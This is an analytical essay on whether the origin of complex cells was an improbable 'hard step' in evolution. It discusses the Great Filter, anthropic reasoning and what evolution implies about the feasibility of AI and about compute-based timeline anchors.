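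In *The timing of evolutionary transitions suggests intelligent life is rare* (2021), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Anders Sandberg and colleagues combined the dates with starting assumptions meant to be neutral about how fast each step happens. They concluded that the expected waiting times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. The dates would look much the same whether a step was hard or far harder, so the "many orders of magnitude" must come mainly from the starting assumptions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledged that much more conservative assumptions, or another explanation for the long delays, could reverse their conclusion.

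### One origin or one surviving line

Nautilus' *The unique merger that made you and ewe and yew* describes the merger of the two cells as "breathtakingly improbable". People usually think so because it happened only once. Human observers were bound to find at least one origin of complex cells in their own past, so only the absence of a second one is informative. The table shows how often a planet with at least one origin would have exactly one, if origins happen independently at a constant rate.

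| Origins expected in the time available | Chance of exactly one, given at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.05% |

A single origin is therefore strong evidence against the step being so easy that ten origins would be expected. But it hardly distinguishes a step that happens about once per planet from one that happens on one planet in a thousand. The table also assumes that every origin leaves living descendants. If only one in ten does, a planet with ten expected origins would have a 58% chance of showing exactly one.

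In *Eukaryogenesis, how special really?*, Booth and Doolittle (2015) objected that claims that the origin of complex cells was singular lack rigorous statistical support. They argued that new discoveries keep filling the gap between prokaryotes and eukaryotes, and that independent units have also merged into larger individuals at other levels of life. They granted that the exact series of steps leading to a red kangaroo or to Mozart was "laughably improbable", but said the same of every other product of evolution. This is a good answer to anyone who multiplies together the odds of each detail, but it doesn't settle how often evolution produces some kind of complex cell by any route, which is the probability that matters for other planets.

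Lane and Martin replied in a letter titled *Eukaryotes really are special, and mitochondria are why*, but mitochondria could make eukaryotes special without having been hard to acquire. Lane had addressed the odds more directly in 2011, giving reasons to doubt that other lines of complex cells had died out. Microbes are much harder to exterminate than large animals because they live in huge populations and can acquire useful genes from one another. The continuity of the planet's chemical cycles suggests that no major group of prokaryotes has disappeared in three billion years. The smallest eukaryotes compete directly with bacteria today, and neither has eliminated the other.

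Lane also calculated the odds that all 1,000 or so species of simple eukaryote without ordinary mitochondria would descend from more complex ancestors by chance. He put them at one in 10<sup>300</sup>, or one in a million if the species represent only 20 independent cases. These are the odds of getting 1,000 or 20 heads in a row, so the calculation treats a simple eukaryote as equally likely to evolve from a complex cell or from a prokaryote. There is no reason to expect this, because a complex cell can become simpler by losing parts it already has, whereas a prokaryote must acquire a partner and build new structures. The pattern shows that simple eukaryotes evolve from prokaryotes more rarely than from complex cells, but it doesn't show that their evolution from prokaryotes is rare on the scale of a planet's lifetime.

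Mills and colleagues offer several reasons a probable event could look unique, one of which is that evidence of other occurrences has been lost. Biologists long thought that eukaryotes had acquired photosynthesis directly from bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they recognized that the amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* had acquired it separately, 90 to 140 million years ago. The older line now includes over 500,000 species of land plants, while biologists know only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, no one would know that photosynthesis had entered eukaryotes twice. Some early fossils that palaeontologists assign to eukaryotes might likewise come from separate mergers of bacteria and archaea.

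The first complex cells might also have prevented later ones from evolving, either by occupying the available niches or by changing the environment in which they had arisen. Booth and Doolittle thought other near-eukaryotes might have existed, but they called it "ecologically naive" to suppose that modern eukaryotes had outcompeted them all. Marinov argued in his Sandwalk comment that a new partnership between prokaryotes need not compete with eukaryotes, so full niches don't explain why biologists see so few such partnerships.

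The scarcity of prokaryotes living inside other prokaryotes is more direct evidence of improbability than the single surviving line of complex cells. *Modeling endosymbioses* describes this scarcity as surprising, given how many prokaryotes there are and how often eukaryotes take in partners. *Host-initiated microbial association leads to stable ectosymbiosis in an ecological model* points out that it is odder still because prokaryotes that exchange nutrients while remaining separate are everywhere. Libby, Kempes and Okie (2023), in *Metabolic compatibility and the rarity of prokaryote endosymbioses*, tested one explanation by pairing computer models of the metabolism of real prokaryotes. More than half of the pairs could grow with one cell inside the other, but the combined cells were less fit than their ancestors and unlikely to overcome that disadvantage by evolving.

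That result supports Lane's suggestion that keeping a partner may be harder than acquiring one. But it applies to partners that grow on the same resources, and Martin thinks the original host and symbiont lived on different ones. An event can also be rare per cell without being rare per planet. If each of the 10<sup>40</sup> prokaryotes in Martin's estimate had a one in 10<sup>35</sup> chance of founding a complex lineage, such lineages would have arisen about 100,000 times. The origin of complex cells would then not be a hard step, even though it would be too rare for biologists ever to observe in living cells.

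### Waiting for oxygen

Carter rejected the possibility that intelligent life evolves quickly because he could think of no reason why it should have taken so long on Earth. Mills and colleagues think it took so long because the Earth was unsuitable for most of its history. Humans need at least 53% to 59% of the present level of oxygen to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. If each major step had to wait for the right conditions, humans could appear late without any step being improbable.

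Complex cells needed much less oxygen. Mills and colleagues put the requirement at 0.001% to 0.4% of the present level, based on the needs of respiration and of making steroids, which eukaryotes use in their membranes. The air has held enough since the Great Oxidation Event, when oxygen first accumulated permanently, 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. This can explain why complex cells did not appear in the first half of Earth's history, but not why only one lineage became complex afterwards. Biologists generally expect several lineages to take advantage when an environmental barrier is removed. To explain the single surviving line, Mills and colleagues therefore also have to appeal to lost evidence of other lineages or to competition. They present their account as a testable alternative to Carter's and don't claim to have refuted his.

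Carter had answered a similar objection in 2007 by treating the rise of oxygen as part of biological evolution, since living things produced it. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, a planet that waits for oxygen is waiting for an improbable event. Watson takes much the same view, but he accepts that the Earth responds slowly. He estimates that about 0.5 billion years passed between the origin of this kind of photosynthesis and the Great Oxidation, and at least another billion between the first eukaryotes and the changes that led to animals. He therefore added periods to the model in which no further hard step can happen. If these periods total D years, the average date of the last step becomes:

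(nT + D) ÷ (n + 1)

The original model fits best with four hard steps if humans appeared 80% of the way through a 5.7-billion-year window. Adding delays totalling 1.5 billion years lowers the best fit to between two and three. One of these steps is the emergence of humans, which leaves one or two in the distant past. Watson proposes photosynthesis and the origin of complex cells for these earlier steps.

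Watson's case for a hard step is stronger for oxygen-producing photosynthesis than for complex cells. Cyanobacteria are the only prokaryotes that can split water to make oxygen, and every eukaryote that does so acquired the ability from them. Complex cells appeared fairly soon after the Great Oxidation, and Watson asks whether they were a nearly inevitable result of it. If only one hard step lies in the distant past, it may well not be the origin of complex cells.

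Watson suggests a test using the atmospheres of other planets. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a hard step, almost none should contain plenty of oxygen made by living things. If Mills and colleagues are right, such oxygen should be common on planets where life has had enough time. But bacteria alone oxygenated the Earth's atmosphere, so finding oxygen elsewhere would not show whether complex cells had evolved there.

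### Complex cells and the Great Filter

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why people see no sign of other civilizations, although the galaxy is about 10 billion years old and even slow ships could cross it in about 100 million years. The first edition of Stephen Webb's book on the paradox, *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens… Where Is Everybody?* (2002), included the rarity of the change from prokaryotes to eukaryotes among fifty possible solutions. Lane and Martin published their energy calculation eight years later, so the proposed solution does not depend on it.

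Hanson divided the path from a suitable planet to a civilization that spreads through the galaxy into nine steps, eight of which Earth has already completed. If no planet seems to have completed all nine, at least one step must be very improbable, or several must be fairly improbable. Hanson asked how much of this Great Filter humanity has already passed.

Suppose astronomers surveyed ten billion suitable planets and found that none had produced an expanding civilization. The average planet's chance of completing every step would then probably be no better than about one in ten billion. If all the past steps were easy, nearly all of that improbability would lie ahead, and humanity would almost certainly never spread beyond the solar system. But if complex cells arise on only one suitable planet in 100 million, the other steps need to stop only about 99 in every 100 planets that get that far.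 If complex cells arise on only one planet in ten billion, the survey result gives no reason to expect any further obstacle, though humanity could still destroy itself.

The argument assumes that we have found no alien signals because there are few or none to find. According to Mills and colleagues, most people who search for alien signals don't find the lack of success puzzling, because they have searched so little of the sky. The argument also assumes that life elsewhere needs an equally improbable step. If other kinds of life can become complex without a merger like the one on Earth, the merger could be extremely rare and still do little to limit how often complex life evolves.

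The evidence that complex cells are improbable must also come from biology. Watson counts the Fermi paradox in favour of hard steps, and the lack of any sign of alien civilisations reasonably suggests that some obstacle makes them rare. But that obstacle could just as well lie in our future as in our past, so the Fermi paradox can't show that it was the origin of complex cells.

Discoveries on other planets could change the estimate. Mills and colleagues note that, on Hanson's reasoning, finding ancient life on Mars would rule out many early candidates for the filter and make a future one more likely. If that life was bacterial and had arisen independently of life on Earth, it would suggest that life begins easily, but the origin of complex cells would remain a possible filter. Fossils of complex cells that evolved independently of Earth's would be much worse news for humanity's future.

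## What would a hard step in cell evolution imply about AI?

People have long treated evolution as evidence that engineers can build an intelligent machine. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the problem to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people mastered it. The philosopher David Chalmers formalized the argument in 2010. He reasoned that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, people probably can too before long. But if complex cells arise on only one in a million planets with life, evolution nearly always fails to produce intelligence, and its success on Earth looks like weaker evidence.

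*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two versions of the argument. Both assume that intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution, meaning it did not take extraordinary luck.

According to the argument from problem difficulty, if a blind process could find a design for intelligence, such designs cannot be very rare, and engineers should be able to find one too. This relies on some confidence in engineers, and someone with enough confidence doesn't need the evolutionary evidence. In his talk slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman listed fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as hard for evolution but fairly easy for people. He therefore treated evolution's difficulty as an upper bound on the difficulty for engineers.

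The argument from evolutionary algorithms is more specific. Engineers could run programs that copy, vary and select candidate designs, on computers fast enough to match the selection that produced human brains. This would require a great deal of computing power but no understanding of how intelligence works.

Shulman and Bostrom objected that, because of the observation selection effect, nobody can infer the shared assumption from the fact that humans evolved. Observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet whether it evolves on most planets with life or, in the hard case, on one in 10<sup>1000</sup>. Shulman contrasted intelligence with sonar, because people could have found themselves on a planet without sonar but not on one without intelligence. If sonar were very hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it, so finding it in bats is evidence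 that it is not so hard.

### Luck in cells and luck in brains

Shulman and Bostrom mention eukaryotes once, in a list of developments whose rarity this selection effect might hide, along with the origin of life, nervous systems and the layout of the Solar System. They do not discuss Lane and Martin's energy argument, but they point out that engineers can run computers on electricity and need not reinvent the molecules that supply a cell with energy, even though much of evolution's effort may have gone into them. In his slides, Shulman similarly writes that early hard steps in general "appear less relevant to AI design".

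They did not apply this to the origin of complex cells, but it applies there too. If Lane and Martin are right, the lucky event gave cells a better energy supply rather than an algorithm for intelligence. An engineer who already has a power supply doesn't need to repeat that event.

Suppose that complex cells arise on one living planet in a million, and that intelligence follows on half of those. Then one living planet in two million produces intelligence. But someone who reruns the evolution of brains starts with complex cells already in place, and will need only about two attempts on average. The table compares this with a case in which intelligence is equally rare overall, but the improbable step is the evolution of brains.

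| Where the luck was | Living planets with complex cells | Share of those that produce intelligence | Average reruns of brain evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cell | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 | about 2 |
| The brain | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |

We can therefore infer little about AI from the overall rarity of intelligence unless we also know which steps made it rare. Evidence that complex cells were improbable does not show that the later steps were easy, and the one-in-two chance in the example is an assumption.

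The example also assumes that the origin of complex cells mattered only for energy. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum, who argued that the way genomes are organized helps an evolutionary search. Muro and colleagues' proposal that non-coding DNA helped early eukaryotes past a barrier in the search for new proteins would have a similar implication. If the first eukaryotes acquired a better way of evolving, an engineer who reruns brain evolution has to supply something equally good, and some of the luck involved in the origin of complex cells becomes relevant to AI again.

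### The price of a rerun

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons to estimate the computing power needed to rerun evolution. They assumed that each of the world's 10<sup>19</sup> insects has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, for a total of 10<sup>24</sup>, and multiplied by ten to include other animals. They allowed for a billion years of evolution, which is longer than nervous systems have existed. To finish in one year, the simulation would have to run a billion times faster than evolution did.

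The remaining input is the computing power needed to simulate one neuron, measured in FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second). A simple model takes about 1,000 FLOPS and an electrically realistic one 1.2 million. More detailed models take thousands of times more, while models that treat groups of neurons together might need only 1 to 10 FLOPS per neuron. Shulman and Bostrom gave the total as 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOPS.

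The low end should be 10<sup>34</sup> FLOPS, because 10<sup>25</sup> neurons at 1 FLOPS each, sped up a billion times, need that much. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that a century of growth in computing power would not be enough. The fastest computer of the time managed 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS, and computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that pace adds about 15 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which just reaches the uncorrected low end of 10<sup>31</sup>. With the corrected figure, their conclusion holds across the whole range.

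Two attempts instead of one would double these numbers, adding about two years of progress at the same pace. Two million attempts would add 42 years. Luck in the evolution of brains could greatly increase the computation needed for a rerun, but luck in the origin of complex cells would not increase it.

Engineers could also waste less effort than natural selection, which is not directed at intelligence and goes largely into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom thought the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and saw no good way to narrow the range. They doubted that the savings would be large enough, so they relied mainly on the argument from problem difficulty.

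### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Our estimate of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve depends partly on how observers should reason from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading rules with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and then you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

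Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of the observers in your reference class, here everyone God created. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin fell heads, but only 1% are if it fell tails. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, so you begin by thinking tails much more likely.

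| | Odds before you learn your room | Odds after you learn it |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | even | 100 to 1 for heads |
| SIA | 100 to 1 for tails | even |

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the mere fact that humans exist is no evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, because every member of the class comes from a planet where it did. If intelligence requires complex cells, our existence is also no evidence about how hard it is for those cells to evolve. Estimates of the difficulty must therefore rest on other evidence, such as the dates of evolutionary steps and the evolution of other species.

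SIA leads to a much stronger conclusion. If intelligence evolves on most living planets, there are about 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many observers like us as in the hard case, and SIA multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily by that factor. Almost no biological evidence could outweigh that factor. SIA also counts against a hard origin of complex cells. Other things being equal, it favours the view that they arise on half of living planets over the view that they arise on one in a million by 500,000 to 1.

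Other things are not quite equal, because we observe a late civilization in an apparently empty galaxy. If intelligence evolved quickly everywhere, few civilizations would be as late as ours, and another civilization might have colonized the Earth first. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that under SIA, intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not 10<sup>1000</sup> times rarer.

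This would strongly support the evolutionary argument for AI, but SIA has consequences that many people find unacceptable. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Biologists also have good reason to be wary of SIA, because it can settle how often cells become complex with very little evidence about cells.

In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Katja Grace argued that SIA makes it less likely that an AI will escape human control and reshape the reachable universe. Such an AI would take Earth past the entire Great Filter, and since nobody else seems to have done this, the whole filter would have to lie behind us. But SIA favours worlds with many civilizations at our stage, in which the past steps were easy and something stops nearly everyone later. If one possible world has a single civilization that reaches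 our stage and then expands, and another has a thousand that reach it and none that expands, SIA favours the second by a thousand to one. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, a summary of her thesis, Grace argued that SSA also makes future obstacles look larger than people would otherwise think, though under SSA the conclusion about AI depends on whether AIs belong to the reference class.

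Grace's argument concerns AI that spreads through space. An AI could match human intelligence without ever leaving Earth, so her conclusion is compatible with using SIA to argue that human-level AI is feasible. Her argument also depends on the biology. If biologists established that complex cells arise on only one planet in ten billion, that would rule out worlds with thousands of nearby civilizations at our stage. SIA would otherwise favour those worlds, so her argument would be much weaker. Shulman and Bostrom raise a different difficulty, which is that advanced civilizations might run simulations containing vast numbers of people with experiences like ours. SIA would then favour worlds where some civilizations do expand and build powerful computers.

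### Clever animals and late hard steps

Under SSA, the most useful evidence comes from outside the human line, because human observers were bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors but not elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and one named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can pass a mirror self-recognition test.

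Evolution therefore got from worms to clever animals several times, so extraordinary luck is a poor explanation. This stretch of evolution matters most to AI engineers. All these animals inherited complex cells, so they provide no evidence about how hard such cells were to evolve, but engineers can skip that step.

They also inherited nervous systems. Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once, so the first neurons could have taken any amount of luck. They think it somewhat unlikely that neurons pose a great hidden design problem, since computer models of single neurons predict their behaviour well. The worms may also have had some less visible feature that made intelligence easy to reach later. Something similar happened with eyes, which evolved in many lineages but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins that the common ancestor already had.

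Another difficulty is that animal intelligence may not scale. A chess program can beat any person at chess without being a useful starting point for a general intelligence, and an octopus's brain might also be a poor starting point. No other lineage has reached human-level abilities, which is some evidence that animal intelligence doesn't scale. That evidence is weaker because humans have driven many species extinct, including their closest relatives, and occupied the niche of dominant tool-user. The first species to reach that level may usually prevent a second from doing so.

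Under the hard-steps model, the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable suggests no more than about seven hard steps. If the origin of complex cells was one of them, fewer are left for the evolution of brains. This connects Lane and Martin's claim to AI, but only modestly, because a single late step could still be extremely hard.

Watson counts the emergence of humans as a hard step, which would mean that evolution needed luck around the stage that produced the abilities AI engineers want. A forum post from October 2022, *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, suggests that apes became humans too quickly for this to be a hard step. The common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived about 6 million years ago, when Earth had roughly 1.1 billion habitable years left. If a hard step happens within such a period, it is about equally likely to happen at any time in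 it, so the chance of it happening in the first 6 million years is only about 0.5%. This reasoning assumes that only an ape could have taken the step. If many kinds of clever animal could have taken it, the wait began much earlier, and the speed of the change in one lineage is not surprising.

Shulman and Bostrom also describe a kind of bad luck that we could not detect from the dates. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on almost every planet, but most are of a type that never leads to human-level intelligence and prevents better types from evolving. The rare planets where human-level intelligence did evolve would show no unusual delay. Engineers who faced the same trap could at least start again with a different design.

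Critics of hard steps wrote in The Space Review that, if they are right, humanlike intelligence would be "a more expected outcome" of the Earth's evolution rather than a cosmic fluke.

### Evolution as a ceiling on computation

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines* brought evolution back into AI forecasting. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra treated computation as the main bottleneck and asked how much would be enough to train a transformative AI. She used several biological comparisons, or anchors, and the most demanding was the evolution anchor, which is the computation in all animal brains from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. At about 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, this comes to 10<sup>41</sup> operations. Shulman and Bostrom's least computationally demanding neuron model, with the low end corrected, gives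 a similar total of about 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> for the whole year's run.

Many readers took the evolution anchor as an upper limit on the computation AI would require. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that someone would also have to simulate the environment in which evolution took place. A commenter on the post calculated that less than half the computation already allotted to brains would provide the equivalent of a high-end graphics card for every 10-metre square of the Earth's surface. Giving one to each of 10<sup>21</sup> worms would instead raise the total by about seven orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom had expected a simple artificial environment to work better than a copy of nature. If so, simulating the environment would add less computation.

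Another commenter remarked that the report left out selection effects. In the forum post of October 2022, the poster raised the same problem, asking whether forecasters should multiply the anchor by N if evolution succeeds on only one planet in N. N could be enormous, which would make the anchor useless as a limit. One commenter replied that N separate attempts are worth much less than one attempt N times as long, so the multiplier should be smaller. The poster answered that this doesn't help if N has no upper bound.

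A better answer is that N should be the number of planets with neurons for each one that goes on to produce intelligence, because Cotra's count begins with the first neurons. In the earlier example that number is at most two, however rare complex cells are. The octopuses and crows are evidence that it is not enormous, although they don't rule out a hard step between clever animals and humans.

### What AI itself now shows

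AI developers never came near the evolution anchor. Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Since then, effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, has grown about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra's figures implied about 3.6-fold. Six years at the faster rate gives roughly 10<sup>29</sup> operations, a trillionth of the evolution anchor. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply from the same month, argues that the hard part was estimating how much computation AI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong.

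AI's abilities with that computation are now direct evidence of what engineers can build. Citing the evaluator METR, Alexander wrote that AI models could already do most tasks that take people seconds, were progressing through those that take hours, and would soon reach those that take a day.

But Shulman and Bostrom were asking about AI that matches people in virtually all domains, which, according to Alexander, nobody had built as of February 2026. He also cites a guess by the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, that AI would have to handle tasks that take a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously begin to improve itself.

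For the abilities that AI already has, this evidence completely replaces the evolutionary argument. It is better evidence because observers could have seen AI research fail, whereas they were bound to find that evolution had produced intelligence. For the abilities AI still lacks, the evolutionary argument retains some weight, since a hard step between clever animals and humans might have involved them. Even for those abilities, AI's recent record is more informative than the history of the cell.

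The success of AI is much weaker evidence of how hard intelligence was to evolve. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they start with products of human intelligence that evolution didn't have.
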